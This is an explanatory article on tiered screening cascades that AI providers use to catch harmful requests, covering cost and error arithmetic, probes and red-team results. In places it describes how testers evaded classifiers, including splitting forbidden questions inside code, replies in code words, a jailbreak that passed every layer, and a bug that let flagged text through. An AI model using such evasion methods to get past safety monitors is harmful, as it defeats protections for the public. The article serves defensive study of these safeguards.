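# Tiered screening of AI model queries under throughput and latency limits

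## What tiered screening is and the terms it needs

Tiered screening is a way to inspect a large flow of items when the best inspection is too slow or too expensive to use on all of them. Every item gets a cheap check, which selects a small share for the expensive one. Airports have screened passengers and baggage this way for decades, and customs services do the same with cargo. Companies that run AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude now use it on the questions people ask and the answers the models write.

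### The path of one query

In the AI case the item is a query, which is whatever a user sends to the model, or an exchange, which is the query plus the model's answer. Suppose a user asks for help with a failing experiment on a respiratory virus. A first check, usually a small classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories), gives the query a score. A low score lets the query pass without the user noticing the check. A high score escalates the exchange to a slower, more accurate second check, which determines whether the provider releases the answer or refuses it. The provider may hold the answer back while the second check runs. Engineers call such a chain a cascade. It can have more than two stages, each determining what goes on to the next, which uses more compute.

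OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a cascade of two checks that scans all conversations with the model. The first check is a fast classifier that picks out conversations that touch on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity, whether or not they are harmful. The second is what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a language model trained to classify responses using the company's list of threats and to block the high-risk ones. The first check may well flag a student's homework question about viruses, but the second should allow it.

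For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. The model already computes these numbers while writing an answer, so the probe needs very little extra computation. When the probe detects signs that harmful text is coming, the system stops sending words to the user while a separate check examines the content. The answer then either resumes or ends.

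### What providers screen for, and when

Most of this effort goes into a few kinds of severe harm, mainly help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that its November 2026 models reach the top grade, Critical, for cybersecurity and the grade below it, High, for biology and chemistry. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has described classifiers in its research that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

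OpenAI's restrictions affect legitimate researchers as well as criminals, because they cover some help that has honest uses, such as improving a method for growing a toxin or chaining several software flaws into one working attack. Researchers who need such help can apply for vetted access, under which a provider loosens safeguards or unlocks stronger capabilities for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

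A screen that misses some harmful exchanges can still be worth running, because one answer is probably not enough for most attacks. OpenAI's working hypothesis in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so frequent refusals or bans would get in the way. The company expects cyber attacks to take dozens to hundreds of turns.

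A provider can have one classifier read the query alone before the model answers, and another read the answer as the model writes it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built a check of the second kind at Anthropic. At every token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate crosses a set limit. The check also depends on the software that enforces it. During testing, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the check had flagged harmful content, and one tester's apparent success in getting past the safeguards turned out to depend on that error.

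Checks can also run after the answer has been sent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists "offline detection and threat disruption" as a layer behind the model's refusals and the live classifiers. These later checks cannot stop the answer from reaching the user, but they don't keep the user waiting, and they can look for patterns across many conversations that no single message would reveal.

This screening is separate from the model's own training to refuse requests. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested several configurations of the same model, some with the biological classifiers switched off. Without the classifiers, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request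 on that test even without the classifiers.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A check gives each item a score and flags those that score above a threshold, which the provider chooses. At any threshold, the check can miss harmful items and flag harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The number of harmful and harmless items flagged also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful.

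Base rates in this field are very low. OpenAI estimated from a simulation on past ChatGPT conversations that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's conversation turns would break its harassment policy. Harassment is very different from weapons work, but the figure gives a sense of scale. The table below uses an invented case with a similar base rate, in which 100 of a million exchanges are harmful. At the higher threshold, the check has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. At the lower threshold, these rates are 95% and 1%. Counts of harmless exchanges are rounded.

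| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 998,900 |
| Lower | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 989,900 |

Lowering the threshold catches 15 more harmful exchanges but raises 9,000 more false alarms, or 600 for each extra catch. Only about one flag in 14 is correct at the higher threshold, and fewer than one in 100 at the lower one, where the false positive rate is 1%. The cause is the low base rate of harmful exchanges. Harmless exchanges outnumber them by about 10,000 to one, so even a small false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

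The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does with the flagged exchange. If the provider refuses every flagged exchange, then at the lower threshold it turns away 10,000 people with innocent questions. If it escalates them to a second check, those people may wait a little longer, but most get their answer. The provider then needs to track the escalation rate, the share of traffic that the first check sends to the second, which in this example rises from about 0.1% to about 1%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the first check escalates and never refuses, so it can flag a larger share of traffic, and a weaker model that is cheaper to run is good enough.

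The detection rate is harder to estimate than the false-alarm rate. A provider can estimate false alarms from a sample of ordinary traffic, because almost all of it is harmless, but to estimate detection it has to collect or invent harmful examples. OpenAI reports that its whole monitoring cascade caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately hard test set, which mixed borderline examples from real traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic ones. These percentages apply to that test set, and an attacker with a new approach may do better or worse against the same system.

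Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many false alarms to accept and then catching as much as possible within that limit. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their query and answer checks and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) while keeping false alarms under fixed caps. For conversations of several turns in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the false alarm rate could exceed the unguarded model's by at most half a percentage point.

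An earlier prototype from the same project had no such cap. The team set it up for robustness and paid testers to attack it. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that draws detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate Sharma and colleagues call impractically high.

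### Throughput, latency and load

Screening is constrained by time as well as by errors. Throughput is the number of items a check handles per unit of time. Latency is the time one item takes from arrival to answer. A provider can double its throughput by doubling its machines without reducing latency. Chat users are sensitive to latency because they watch the answer appear word by word, and Sharma and colleagues say a usable safeguard must let the first word appear quickly and the rest of the text stream without interruption. OpenAI warns its customers that extra safety checks "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

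Load connects throughput and latency. It is the rate at which items arrive at a check divided by the rate the check can handle, so a second check that can process 100 exchanges a second and receives 90 has a load of 0.9. Delay rises steeply as load nears 1, because a busy check has little spare capacity to absorb a sudden burst. Lowering the first check's threshold raises the load on the second. In the example above, it sends the second check more than nine times as many exchanges, and a check sized for the old flow could not keep up.

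### Why the best check does not run on everything

The simplest design would have no tiers and give every exchange the best check available. In Anthropic's 2025 work, after the prototype, Sharma and colleagues trained improved classifiers on a smaller model and ran them on all traffic, without a lighter first stage. In automated tests, the guarded model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to serve the model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

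Those are averages over traffic that is nearly all harmless, so nearly all the extra computation went to people who had asked nothing dangerous. An increase of 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 more refusals in every million conversations. The estimate is rough because it is based on a difference of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also applies only to a rule set for chemical weapons. With the prototype's wider rules, the same methods had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

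Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic judged the costs moderate and the system practical. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, another Anthropic team with several of the same members, wrote that those costs had limited its deployment. The later judgment carries more weight because the costs recur on every query for as long as the provider runs the safeguard.

Better checks also tend to need more compute. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks. Cunningham and colleagues then tested a classifier that reads the query and answer together, which catches coded language that looks harmless in the answer alone. Testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new classifier used about 50% more compute than the separate query and answer classifiers it replaced. Later cascades needed far less compute, and one flagged only 0.05% of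 traffic.

### The same problem at airports and ports

Airports faced this problem much earlier. The US National Research Council, in its *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999), counted more than 600 million passengers a year on American carriers and roughly a billion bags. It assumed one aircraft lost to a bomb every ten years. Those figures imply about one such bomb in ten billion bags, a base rate a million times lower than in the table above. The council concluded that neither opening every bag nor running every checked bag through an explosives scanner was feasible at the time.

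Airlines instead used a computer program to compare booking records with criteria drawn from past attackers, an early form of the passenger scoring that later US programmes developed. It picked out 3 to 8% of passengers on average. These passengers, called selectees, had their bags either scanned for explosives or matched, meaning that a bag was held back unless its owner boarded. Airlines could also choose passengers for bag matching at random, whatever their score.

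A risk score of this kind belongs to a person, a shipment or an account, and it exists before anyone inspects anything. The score from a first check belongs to the item itself. AI providers use both. OpenAI, for example, has its model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that it rates as higher risk. The vocabularies of the three fields line up fairly well:

| | Airport | Port | AI provider |
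|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Passenger | Container | Query |
| Risk score set beforehand | Prescreening score | Manifest score, from the cargo list | Account score |
| Item picked for a closer look | Selectee | Container held for inspection | Escalated query |
| Expensive check | Pat-down | Manual opening | Large classifier |

The comparison is imperfect because a query is only text. A smuggler needs a new bag or container for each attempt and risks losing it, but anyone can copy a wording that has worked once and send it again for free, or post it for strangers to use. This is why Anthropic and OpenAI worry so much about universal jailbreaks.

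The other difference is volume. A passenger goes through the checkpoint once per trip, while one user can send thousands of queries and learn something from each refusal. Cunningham and colleagues report that in tests of Anthropic's older classifiers, paid attackers sent 695,000 queries and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, about one for every 53,000 queries. That rate would be very good for a border post, but it is less reassuring against someone who can automate the attempts. Every failed attempt does, however, leave a trace on the account that made it.

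## How a cheap check and an expensive check combine

A cascade saves money by keeping most traffic away from the expensive check, but it therefore misses some queries that check would have caught. A few short formulas give the size of each effect, and most design choices in a two-check cascade follow from them.

### Cost per query

Let c1 be the cost of running the first check on one query, c2 the cost of running the second, and e the escalation rate. Every query incurs c1, and a share e of them also incurs c2, so the average cost per query is

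C = c1 + e·c2

The second check accounts for more than half of this when e·c2 exceeds c1, which is the same as

c2/c1 > 1/e

If the first check escalates 10% of queries, the second check uses more compute in total than the first only if it uses more than ten times as much per query.

The formula fits the figures that Cunningham and colleagues published for one of Anthropic's cascades. The first check used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting c2 to 1 gives C = 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433. The first check accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share the team reported. The second check uses only 3 times as much compute as the first, far below the 10 times at which both would contribute equally, so an engineer who wants to reduce the total should start with the first check. Halving the first check's compute would save 38% of the total, while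 halving the escalation rate would save only 12%.

When the first check is a probe, the balance reverses, and the second check accounts for nearly all the computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. This makes c1 close to zero, so C is approximately e·c2. When the team put a probe in front of a second check of the same size as before, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The formula then gives C = 0.055, which is 7.9 times lower than 0.433 and consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction the team reported. The probe's threshold almost entirely determines the total computation, because C rises in proportion to the escalation rate.

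A cascade uses less compute than running the second check on every query whenever c1/c2 is below 1 − e, which is true of almost any sensible design. It is harder to determine how much detection the provider gives up.

### What the pair catches

Suppose the system refuses a query only if both checks flag it. Let d1 be the share of harmful queries that the first check escalates, and d2 the share of those escalated harmful queries that the second check flags. The detection rate of the whole system is

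D = d1 × d2

If f1 is the share of harmless queries that the first check escalates, and f2 the share of those that the second check flags, the system's false positive rate is

F = f1 × f2

The same arithmetic applies when doctors give a second test only to patients who test positive on the first. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, on neglected tropical diseases, recommends a highly sensitive test followed by a highly specific one. The second test can be slower and more expensive because few patients need it. If the first test detects 95% of infections and the second 80%, the pair detects 76%, which is worse than either test alone, but the second test reduces false positives.

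Since d2 cannot be larger than 1, D can never exceed d1. A harmful query that the first check passes never reaches the second, so the second check's quality makes no difference there. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, make the same point about patients whom a poor first test wrongly clears. With d1 at 0.95, improving d2 from 0.9 to 0.99 raises D from about 0.86 to 0.94, and even a perfect second check would leave 5% of harmful queries undetected. Designers therefore set the first threshold low. For the cascade with the one-third-cost first check, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which that check flagged the vast majority of attacks their own testers had collected. The same limit applies to port inspection when inspectors clear a container based on its score and never open it.

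Longer cascades miss more harmful items because every stage multiplies D by another number below 1. *Cascade Learning by Optimally Partitioning* (2015) gives the system's detection rate as the product of the stages' rates. If each of ten stages passed on 95% of the harmful items reaching it, the system would catch only about 60% of all harmful items.

Counting every escalation as a catch also overstates the detection rate, since some escalated queries will still get through. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested gates that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action such as deleting a database. One gate, a language model acting as a judge, often referred actions to a human reviewer. It missed 1.4% of the actions it should have blocked if referrals counted as catches, and 9.8% if they did not. A provider that reports d1 as its detection rate is likewise counting every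 escalation as a catch.

### One million queries

The example below assumes 10 harmful queries in a million. This base rate is lower than the one in the previous section's table and may be closer to the truth for weapons work. The first check has d1 = 0.95 and f1 = 5.5%. Among escalated queries, the second check has d2 = 0.9 and f2 = 0.9%. The detection rates are invented, but the escalation and refusal rates are close to those of Anthropic's probe cascade.

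| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 10 | 999,990 |
| Escalated by the first check | 9.5 | about 55,000 |
| Refused after the second check | about 8.6 | about 495 |
| Answered | about 1.4 | about 999,495 |

The system catches 85.5% of harmful queries and refuses about one harmless query in 2,000, but only 1.7% of its refusals are correct (fewer than 9 of roughly 504).

Before any check, the odds that a query is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. The first check escalates harmful queries about 17 times as often as harmless ones (0.95/0.055), which raises the odds to about 1 in 5,800. The second check flags escalated harmful queries 100 times as often as escalated harmless ones, which raises the odds to about 1 to 58, so about 58 harmless queries are refused for each harmful one. For half of all refusals to be correct, f2, the share of escalated harmless queries that the second check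 flags, would have to fall from 0.9% to about 0.016% if the detection rates stayed the same.

A provider can probably accept this if the only consequence is a refused answer. It could not reasonably ban an account over one refusal, because about 98 in 100 such bans would be wrong. Further evidence can reduce that error rate. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that one positive test for a rare disease is almost uninformative, but enough repeated tests give a reliable diagnosis. In the example, a third check as discriminating as the second would make about 63% of the remaining refusals correct. Both results assume that the tests' errors are independent of one another, given the true condition of the patient or query.

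### When both checks make the same mistakes

The formulas for D and F are exact only if d2 and f2 are measured on escalated queries. An engineer is more likely to know the second check's rate on ordinary traffic, and multiplying that rate by f1 assumes that the two checks are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers often assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and manufacturers typically do not report how their tests depend on each other.

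Suppose the second check, tried on ordinary traffic, flags 0.1% of harmless queries, or about 1,000 in a million. In the example, 495 of these are among the 5.5% that the first check also flags, so the system wrongly refuses them. Multiplying 0.1% by f1 predicts only 55 wrongful refusals per million, because it assumes the two checks make errors independently. In practice their errors can overlap. For example, both are likely to flag a student's question about how a toxin works.

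Statisticians correct for this with a covariance term, as *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* does for tests of a disease in sheep:

F = f1 × g2 + covariance

Here g2 is the second check's false positive rate on all harmless traffic. The covariance is zero if the checks err independently and positive if they tend to flag the same harmless queries. In the example, the covariance accounts for 440 of the 495 refusals.

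Detection also has a covariance term, and a positive value increases detection. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, a study of COVID-19 testing, notes that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among patients who were positive on the first and less sensitive among the rest. A cascade benefits from the increase and is unaffected by the decrease, because the second check never sees the queries that the first one passed. The effect is small when both checks are good. If they would separately catch 95% and 90% of all harmful queries, D must lie between 85% and 90% however their errors overlap. F, in the same example, could lie anywhere from zero to 0.1%. So wrongly assuming independence on familiar traffic mainly results in unexpected refusals. But against a new attack that each check catches only half the time, D could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

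The second check in a cascade is meant to clear the first check's false alarms, but it cannot clear a query that it also flags by mistake. Two classifiers built from similar models and trained on the same data will wrongly flag many of the same queries.

Many systems use the opposite rule, under which any one layer can block. An attack then succeeds only if every layer misses it, so the combined miss rate depends on how often the layers miss the same attacks. Yang measured this overlap on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. A layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% by itself and 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, almost exactly what independence predicts. In Yang's terms, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6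 independent layers, and the rules plus a judge to about two. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

A layer's accuracy when tested alone was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught none of the actions that a panel of three judges had missed. Working differently from the other layers is not enough either, since the rules' miss rate was 53% on a set of actions they were not written for. Yang's tests also did not include an attacker who adapts to the gates, and anyone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

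A cascade can also benefit when its two checks make different errors on harmful queries, if the final decision uses both scores. In Anthropic's probe cascade, the final score for an escalated exchange gives 55% of the weight to the probe's score and 45% to the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier agreed less about which attacks looked harmful than two classifiers did, although all were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The bound D ≤ d1 still holds, because the combined score is only used for exchanges the probe escalates.

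### Setting the two thresholds

The provider controls two thresholds, t1 on the first check and t2 on the second. Its problem is to choose them so as to

maximize D, subject to C ≤ B and F ≤ α

where B is the compute budget per query and α the largest acceptable share of wrongful refusals. The budget translates directly into a limit on escalation, e ≤ (B − c1)/c2. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, e is almost the same number as f1. A compute budget is therefore, in effect, a cap on the first check's false positive rate.

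The best rule under such a cap flags the queries whose scores have the highest likelihood ratios. A score's likelihood ratio is the share of harmful queries that receive it divided by the share of harmless queries that do. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, states that this rule has the highest detection rate of all rules with the same false positive rate.

Flagging queries in order of likelihood ratio, highest first, catches the most harmful queries for a given number of false alarms. Suppose a rule flags group A, which contains 1% of all harmless queries and 5% of all harmful ones, but passes group B, which contains 1% of all harmless queries and 20% of all harmful ones. The likelihood ratios are 5 for A and 20 for B. Flagging B instead of A would catch 15 percentage points more of the harmful queries with the same number of false alarms. Any rule that doesn't rank by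 likelihood ratio can be improved by a swap like this.

The base rate does not affect the ranking, because it scales every query's odds by the same factor. A score does not have to be an accurate probability, as long as higher scores go with higher likelihood ratios. If the very highest scores mostly went to harmless text from biology textbooks, a simple threshold would no longer be the best rule. The Neyman–Pearson lemma also supports combining the scores of two checks. When the checks err independently, the likelihood ratio of their joint result is the product of their separate ratios, so the log likelihood ratios add up. A classifier's raw output is roughly a log likelihood ratio, so raw outputs can be added too. When the errors overlap, adding the outputs counts the shared evidence twice.

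The lemma treats the first check as if it made the final decision. In a cascade, escalating a query helps only if the second check gets it right where the first would have got it wrong. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that the best escalation rule depends on the difference between the two models' chances of being right. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, trained a second probe to predict that difference for each query. In one test conversation, about damaging someone's tyres, the safety probe confidently rated the risk as low. A rule that escalates uncertain cases therefore did not escalate it, but the second probe did.

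Escalating as many queries as the budget allows can reduce accuracy. Pona and colleagues also tried a second check that was worse on average than the first. When the budget allowed 80% of queries to be escalated, the older method escalated all 80%, as it was built to do. Their method stopped at about 35% and was more accurate, because past that point the second check mostly overturned correct decisions.

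The same paper shows how unreliable thresholds can be when they come from a small sample. The team wanted at least 80% accuracy and tried 500 random splits of its data. Thresholds accepted just because they met the target on the sample missed it on fresh data in 44% of trials. A method with a proper statistical test missed in 6%, but it escalated more than twice as often and found no threshold it could certify in a third of trials.

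Another option is to limit missed attacks instead of refusals. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) maximizes usefulness to harmless users while keeping the missed-attack rate below a set limit, with a stated level of statistical confidence. The guarantee covers only attacks like those in the calibration data, so this approach is not necessarily safer than capping refusals, as Sharma and colleagues did at Anthropic. A cap on refusals is also easier to verify.

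With more than two stages there are more thresholds to balance. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) proves that at the optimum each threshold yields the same gain in accuracy per unit of extra cost. Otherwise the designer could escalate more where the gain is higher and less elsewhere, and improve accuracy at the same cost. In the paper's tests, where language models answered benchmark questions, stages beyond the second rarely helped. Cascades of two models beat the best affordable single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points, but allowing a third, fourth or fifth model failed to help in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. Simulations suggest the reason is that some questions are hard for every model. In them, a third model helped on four of five benchmarks when the confidence score reflected only the current model's errors. The gain disappeared when the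 score also reflected how hard the question was for every model, because the cascade then escalated many questions that the later models got wrong too.

### Passing, blocking or escalating

So far the first check has had two options, to pass a query or escalate it. It could also block the worst ones outright and save the cost of the second check. To see when that makes sense, let p be the probability that a query is harmful given its first score, M the harm done by answering a harmful query, and A the harm done by refusing a harmless one. Each action has an expected loss:

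| Action | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Pass | p·M |
| Block | (1 − p)·A |
| Escalate | c2 + p·(1 − d2)·M + (1 − p)·f2·A |

Passing is best when p is near zero and blocking is best when p is near one. Escalating costs a little at any p, but it avoids most of the loss from either mistake, so it wins in the middle. Setting the losses equal in pairs gives the edges of the middle band:

lower edge = (c2 + f2·A) / (d2·M + f2·A)

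upper edge = ((1 − f2)·A − c2) / ((1 − f2)·A + (1 − d2)·M)

The provider passes queries that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and escalates the rest to the second check. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a medical version called "believe the extreme", in which only patients with an indeterminate first result take the second test.

Suppose c2, the loss from one run of the second check, is 1 unit, a wrongful refusal is a loss of 1,000 and a missed attack is a loss of 100,000, with d2 and f2 as before. The lower edge is then about 1 in 9,000 and the upper edge about 9%. Setting c2 to zero would move the lower edge only to about 1 in 10,000, so the main reason not to escalate a very safe-looking query is that the second check might wrongly refuse it. In a busy system, c2 should also include the delay that each escalation causes.

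With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a query reaches the upper edge of 9% only if its score is about 9,900 times as common among harmful queries as among harmless ones, and few cheap checks discriminate that well. *Guided-Processing Outperforms Duty-Cycling for Energy-Efficient Systems* (2017) proves that if the probability at some stage of a detection cascade can never rise as high as the threshold for an early positive decision, the system never makes one. This is a good reason to use a first check that only escalates, like Anthropic's. Blocking at the first stage suits fields where attacks are more common or false alarms do less harm.

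The derivation assigns a penalty to each unit of compute, while the provider usually has a fixed compute budget. The two formulations are equivalent. *Feature-Sharing in Cascade Detection Systems with Multiple Applications* (2017) shows that the penalty for passing an item to the next stage is the compute the next check uses multiplied by a single number, the Lagrange multiplier, which reflects how tight the budget is. A smaller budget raises the multiplier and narrows the middle band. The formulas treat d2 and f2 as constant across the band, which is only approximately true when the two checks share errors.

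*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses the three-band rule to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. A probe scores each query first, and a language model checks those in the middle band. The simplest version, which extends the band equally on either side of the probe's normal threshold, is suboptimal. A better method starts with every query going to the language model, then returns queries to the probe from the bottom or the top of the range of probe scores, whichever adds less error per model call avoided.

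In measuring error, the Google DeepMind team weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Per query, this still treats a miss as much worse than a false alarm, because ordinary queries far outnumber attacks. If one query in 100,000 is an attack, one percentage point of false positives covers 100,000 times as many queries as one percentage point of misses, so the weights treat one missed attack as being as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

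## Screening cascades that AI developers have built and tested

The first check largely determines how much compute a cascade uses and what it misses. AI developers have built first checks from topic filters, small language models and probes. Their published tests differ considerably in how hard testers tried to break the system, which affects how much the results can be trusted.

### Filtering by topic

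A topic filter, such as the first check on GPT-6 Astra, identifies subject matter without assessing harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an earlier cascade whose filter detects only whether content is about biology. The second check is a reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, which sorts responses into OpenAI's categories of biological threat. One category is help with weapons that has almost no legitimate use. Another is practical help with designing, growing or releasing a self-replicating biological agent, help that a vaccine developer might also need. The cascade is meant to block both and allow general scientific explanations.

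OpenAI first ran this cascade on all traffic to ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and uses other tools for its user. With GPT-5, the cascade scans the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer.

Vocabulary usually shows whether a conversation is about biology, but its danger can depend on one laboratory detail. Because the filter checks only the topic, it can be small and fast, and OpenAI can redraw the line between dangerous and harmless biology without retraining it. The drawback is that the filter also escalates harmless biology questions, which adds load and keeps the escalation rate from falling much below biology's share of traffic.

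OpenAI reports that the filter detected 96.0% of biology conversations, and that 73.7% of the conversations it flagged were about biology. The reasoning model detected 83.8% of dangerous content, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. Its test set was deliberately hard, with borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. On ordinary traffic, where dangerous content is far rarer, a much smaller share of its flags would be correct.

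If both detection rates held on the same traffic, the cascade would catch about 80% of dangerous biology (0.960 × 0.838). The true figure could be higher, because most attacks are easier to recognise than those in the test set, or lower, because an attacker can disguise a biology question as something else. OpenAI has since reported 94.8% for its whole cascade, but on a different test set, so that figure does not show how much the system has improved.

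OpenAI also paid outsiders to attack GPT-5. Nineteen people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours over ten days and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three of these produced specific information of practical use for a weapon, and OpenAI says the second check would have blocked all three. On a public platform run by the security company Gray Swan, testers made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 as successful. OpenAI reviewed 60 of these and concluded that the second check would have blocked 58 and that the other two were not real successes.

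The most demanding test came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found one jailbreak that got past every layer, helped by access to the monitor's design, its written reasoning and OpenAI's biology policy. OpenAI was fixing the jailbreak when the card came out, and argues that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account. That is probably true of an attacker with one account, but less likely to be true of one who spreads the attempts over many.

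### A small language model as the first check

The first check in Anthropic's two-stage cascade is a small internal language model that screens for attempts to get harmful answers, so an ordinary biology question should pass without escalation. The second check is a larger model, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for the task.

Both checks read the query and the answer together, because testers had found two ways around Anthropic's older design, which used separate classifiers for the query and the answer. Some testers scattered pieces of a forbidden question through harmless-looking computer code and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model reply in code words, such as the names of food flavourings in place of chemical reagents.

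Such tricks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions under two such attacks. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. The difference concerned the team because it suggests that attackers can find variants that lower the model's score less.

The two-stage cascade needs 5.4 times less computation than the single large classifier it replaced. Replacing the large classifier with a newer, more efficient one cut computation by a factor of three, and the cascade and other engineering changes account for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The small model accounts for most of the cascade's computation because it processes every word of every exchange.

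### How a probe scores an unfinished answer

A probe avoids most of that work, because the protected model has already turned the text into activations. Let ψ_t be the list of activations at token t, joined together from all the model's layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

W is the list of weights, b is a constant and p_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A score z_t of 0 means a probability of 50%, 3 means about 95% and −4 means about 2%.

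The formula gives the earlier estimate of about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier. The model in that estimate has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, and each activation needs one multiplication and one addition (2 × 46 × 4,096). The separate classifier has 4 billion parameters and uses roughly two operations for each.

Such a simple formula can react strongly to a single odd token. The team therefore trains the probe on the average of the last 16 scores:

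z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2, the high score alone corresponds to near certainty of harm, while the average of about −1.4 corresponds to a probability of 20%. A harmful passage should score high for many tokens in a row, so it still raises the average. A 16-token window worked best in the team's tests, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

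Training is harder, because each label applies to a whole exchange while the probe has to score an answer that the model is still writing. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns into dangerous instructions. The probe receives the same activations during both openings, but one example is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless". A standard training loss, which counts every token equally, therefore pushes the probe's estimated probability of harm towards 50% throughout the harmless paragraph.

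Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe's score is high:

L = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), with w_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s)

Here y is the label of the exchange, and ℓ is the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label. The full formula also divides the scores in the exponents by a temperature, which controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The team set this temperature to 1.

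If the first half of the positions in a harmful exchange score −4 and the rest score 3, the first half gets about 0.1% of the total weight, so the probe can rate it as harmless with almost no penalty. If a harmless exchange has 100 positions at −4 and one at 3, that one position gets about 92% of the weight, so the probe receives a large penalty for scoring it too high. This fits how the system works in practice, because one flag is enough to interrupt an answer.

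Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and the two together worked best. The team tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not used in training. A probe that used every layer let through about 1.4% of attacks, while probes with fewer layers did worse. The full probe beat the small model from the two-stage cascade and almost matched the larger Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions than either of those models did. This probably matters less for a first check, which only escalates, than for a check that refuses.

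### Cheap monitors and attackers who had never met them

Anthropic had tested simpler probes a year earlier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared several low-compute ways to detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. They trained each one on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. For comparison, they trained separate classifiers of four sizes, which added between 0.6% and 25% to the protected model's computation.

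One probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt. It did worse than even the smallest classifier, because a short dangerous passage in a long prompt barely changes the average. A second version computed a running average of the token scores and took its highest value. It added almost no overhead and performed better than the classifier that added 2%, but worse than the one that added 9%.

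The team also tried copying the protected model's last layer and retraining only the copy to detect harm. The copy uses the activations from the earlier layers, so it adds only one layer of computation. It performed about as well as the separate classifier that added 25% more computation. Retraining more layers did not clearly improve performance.

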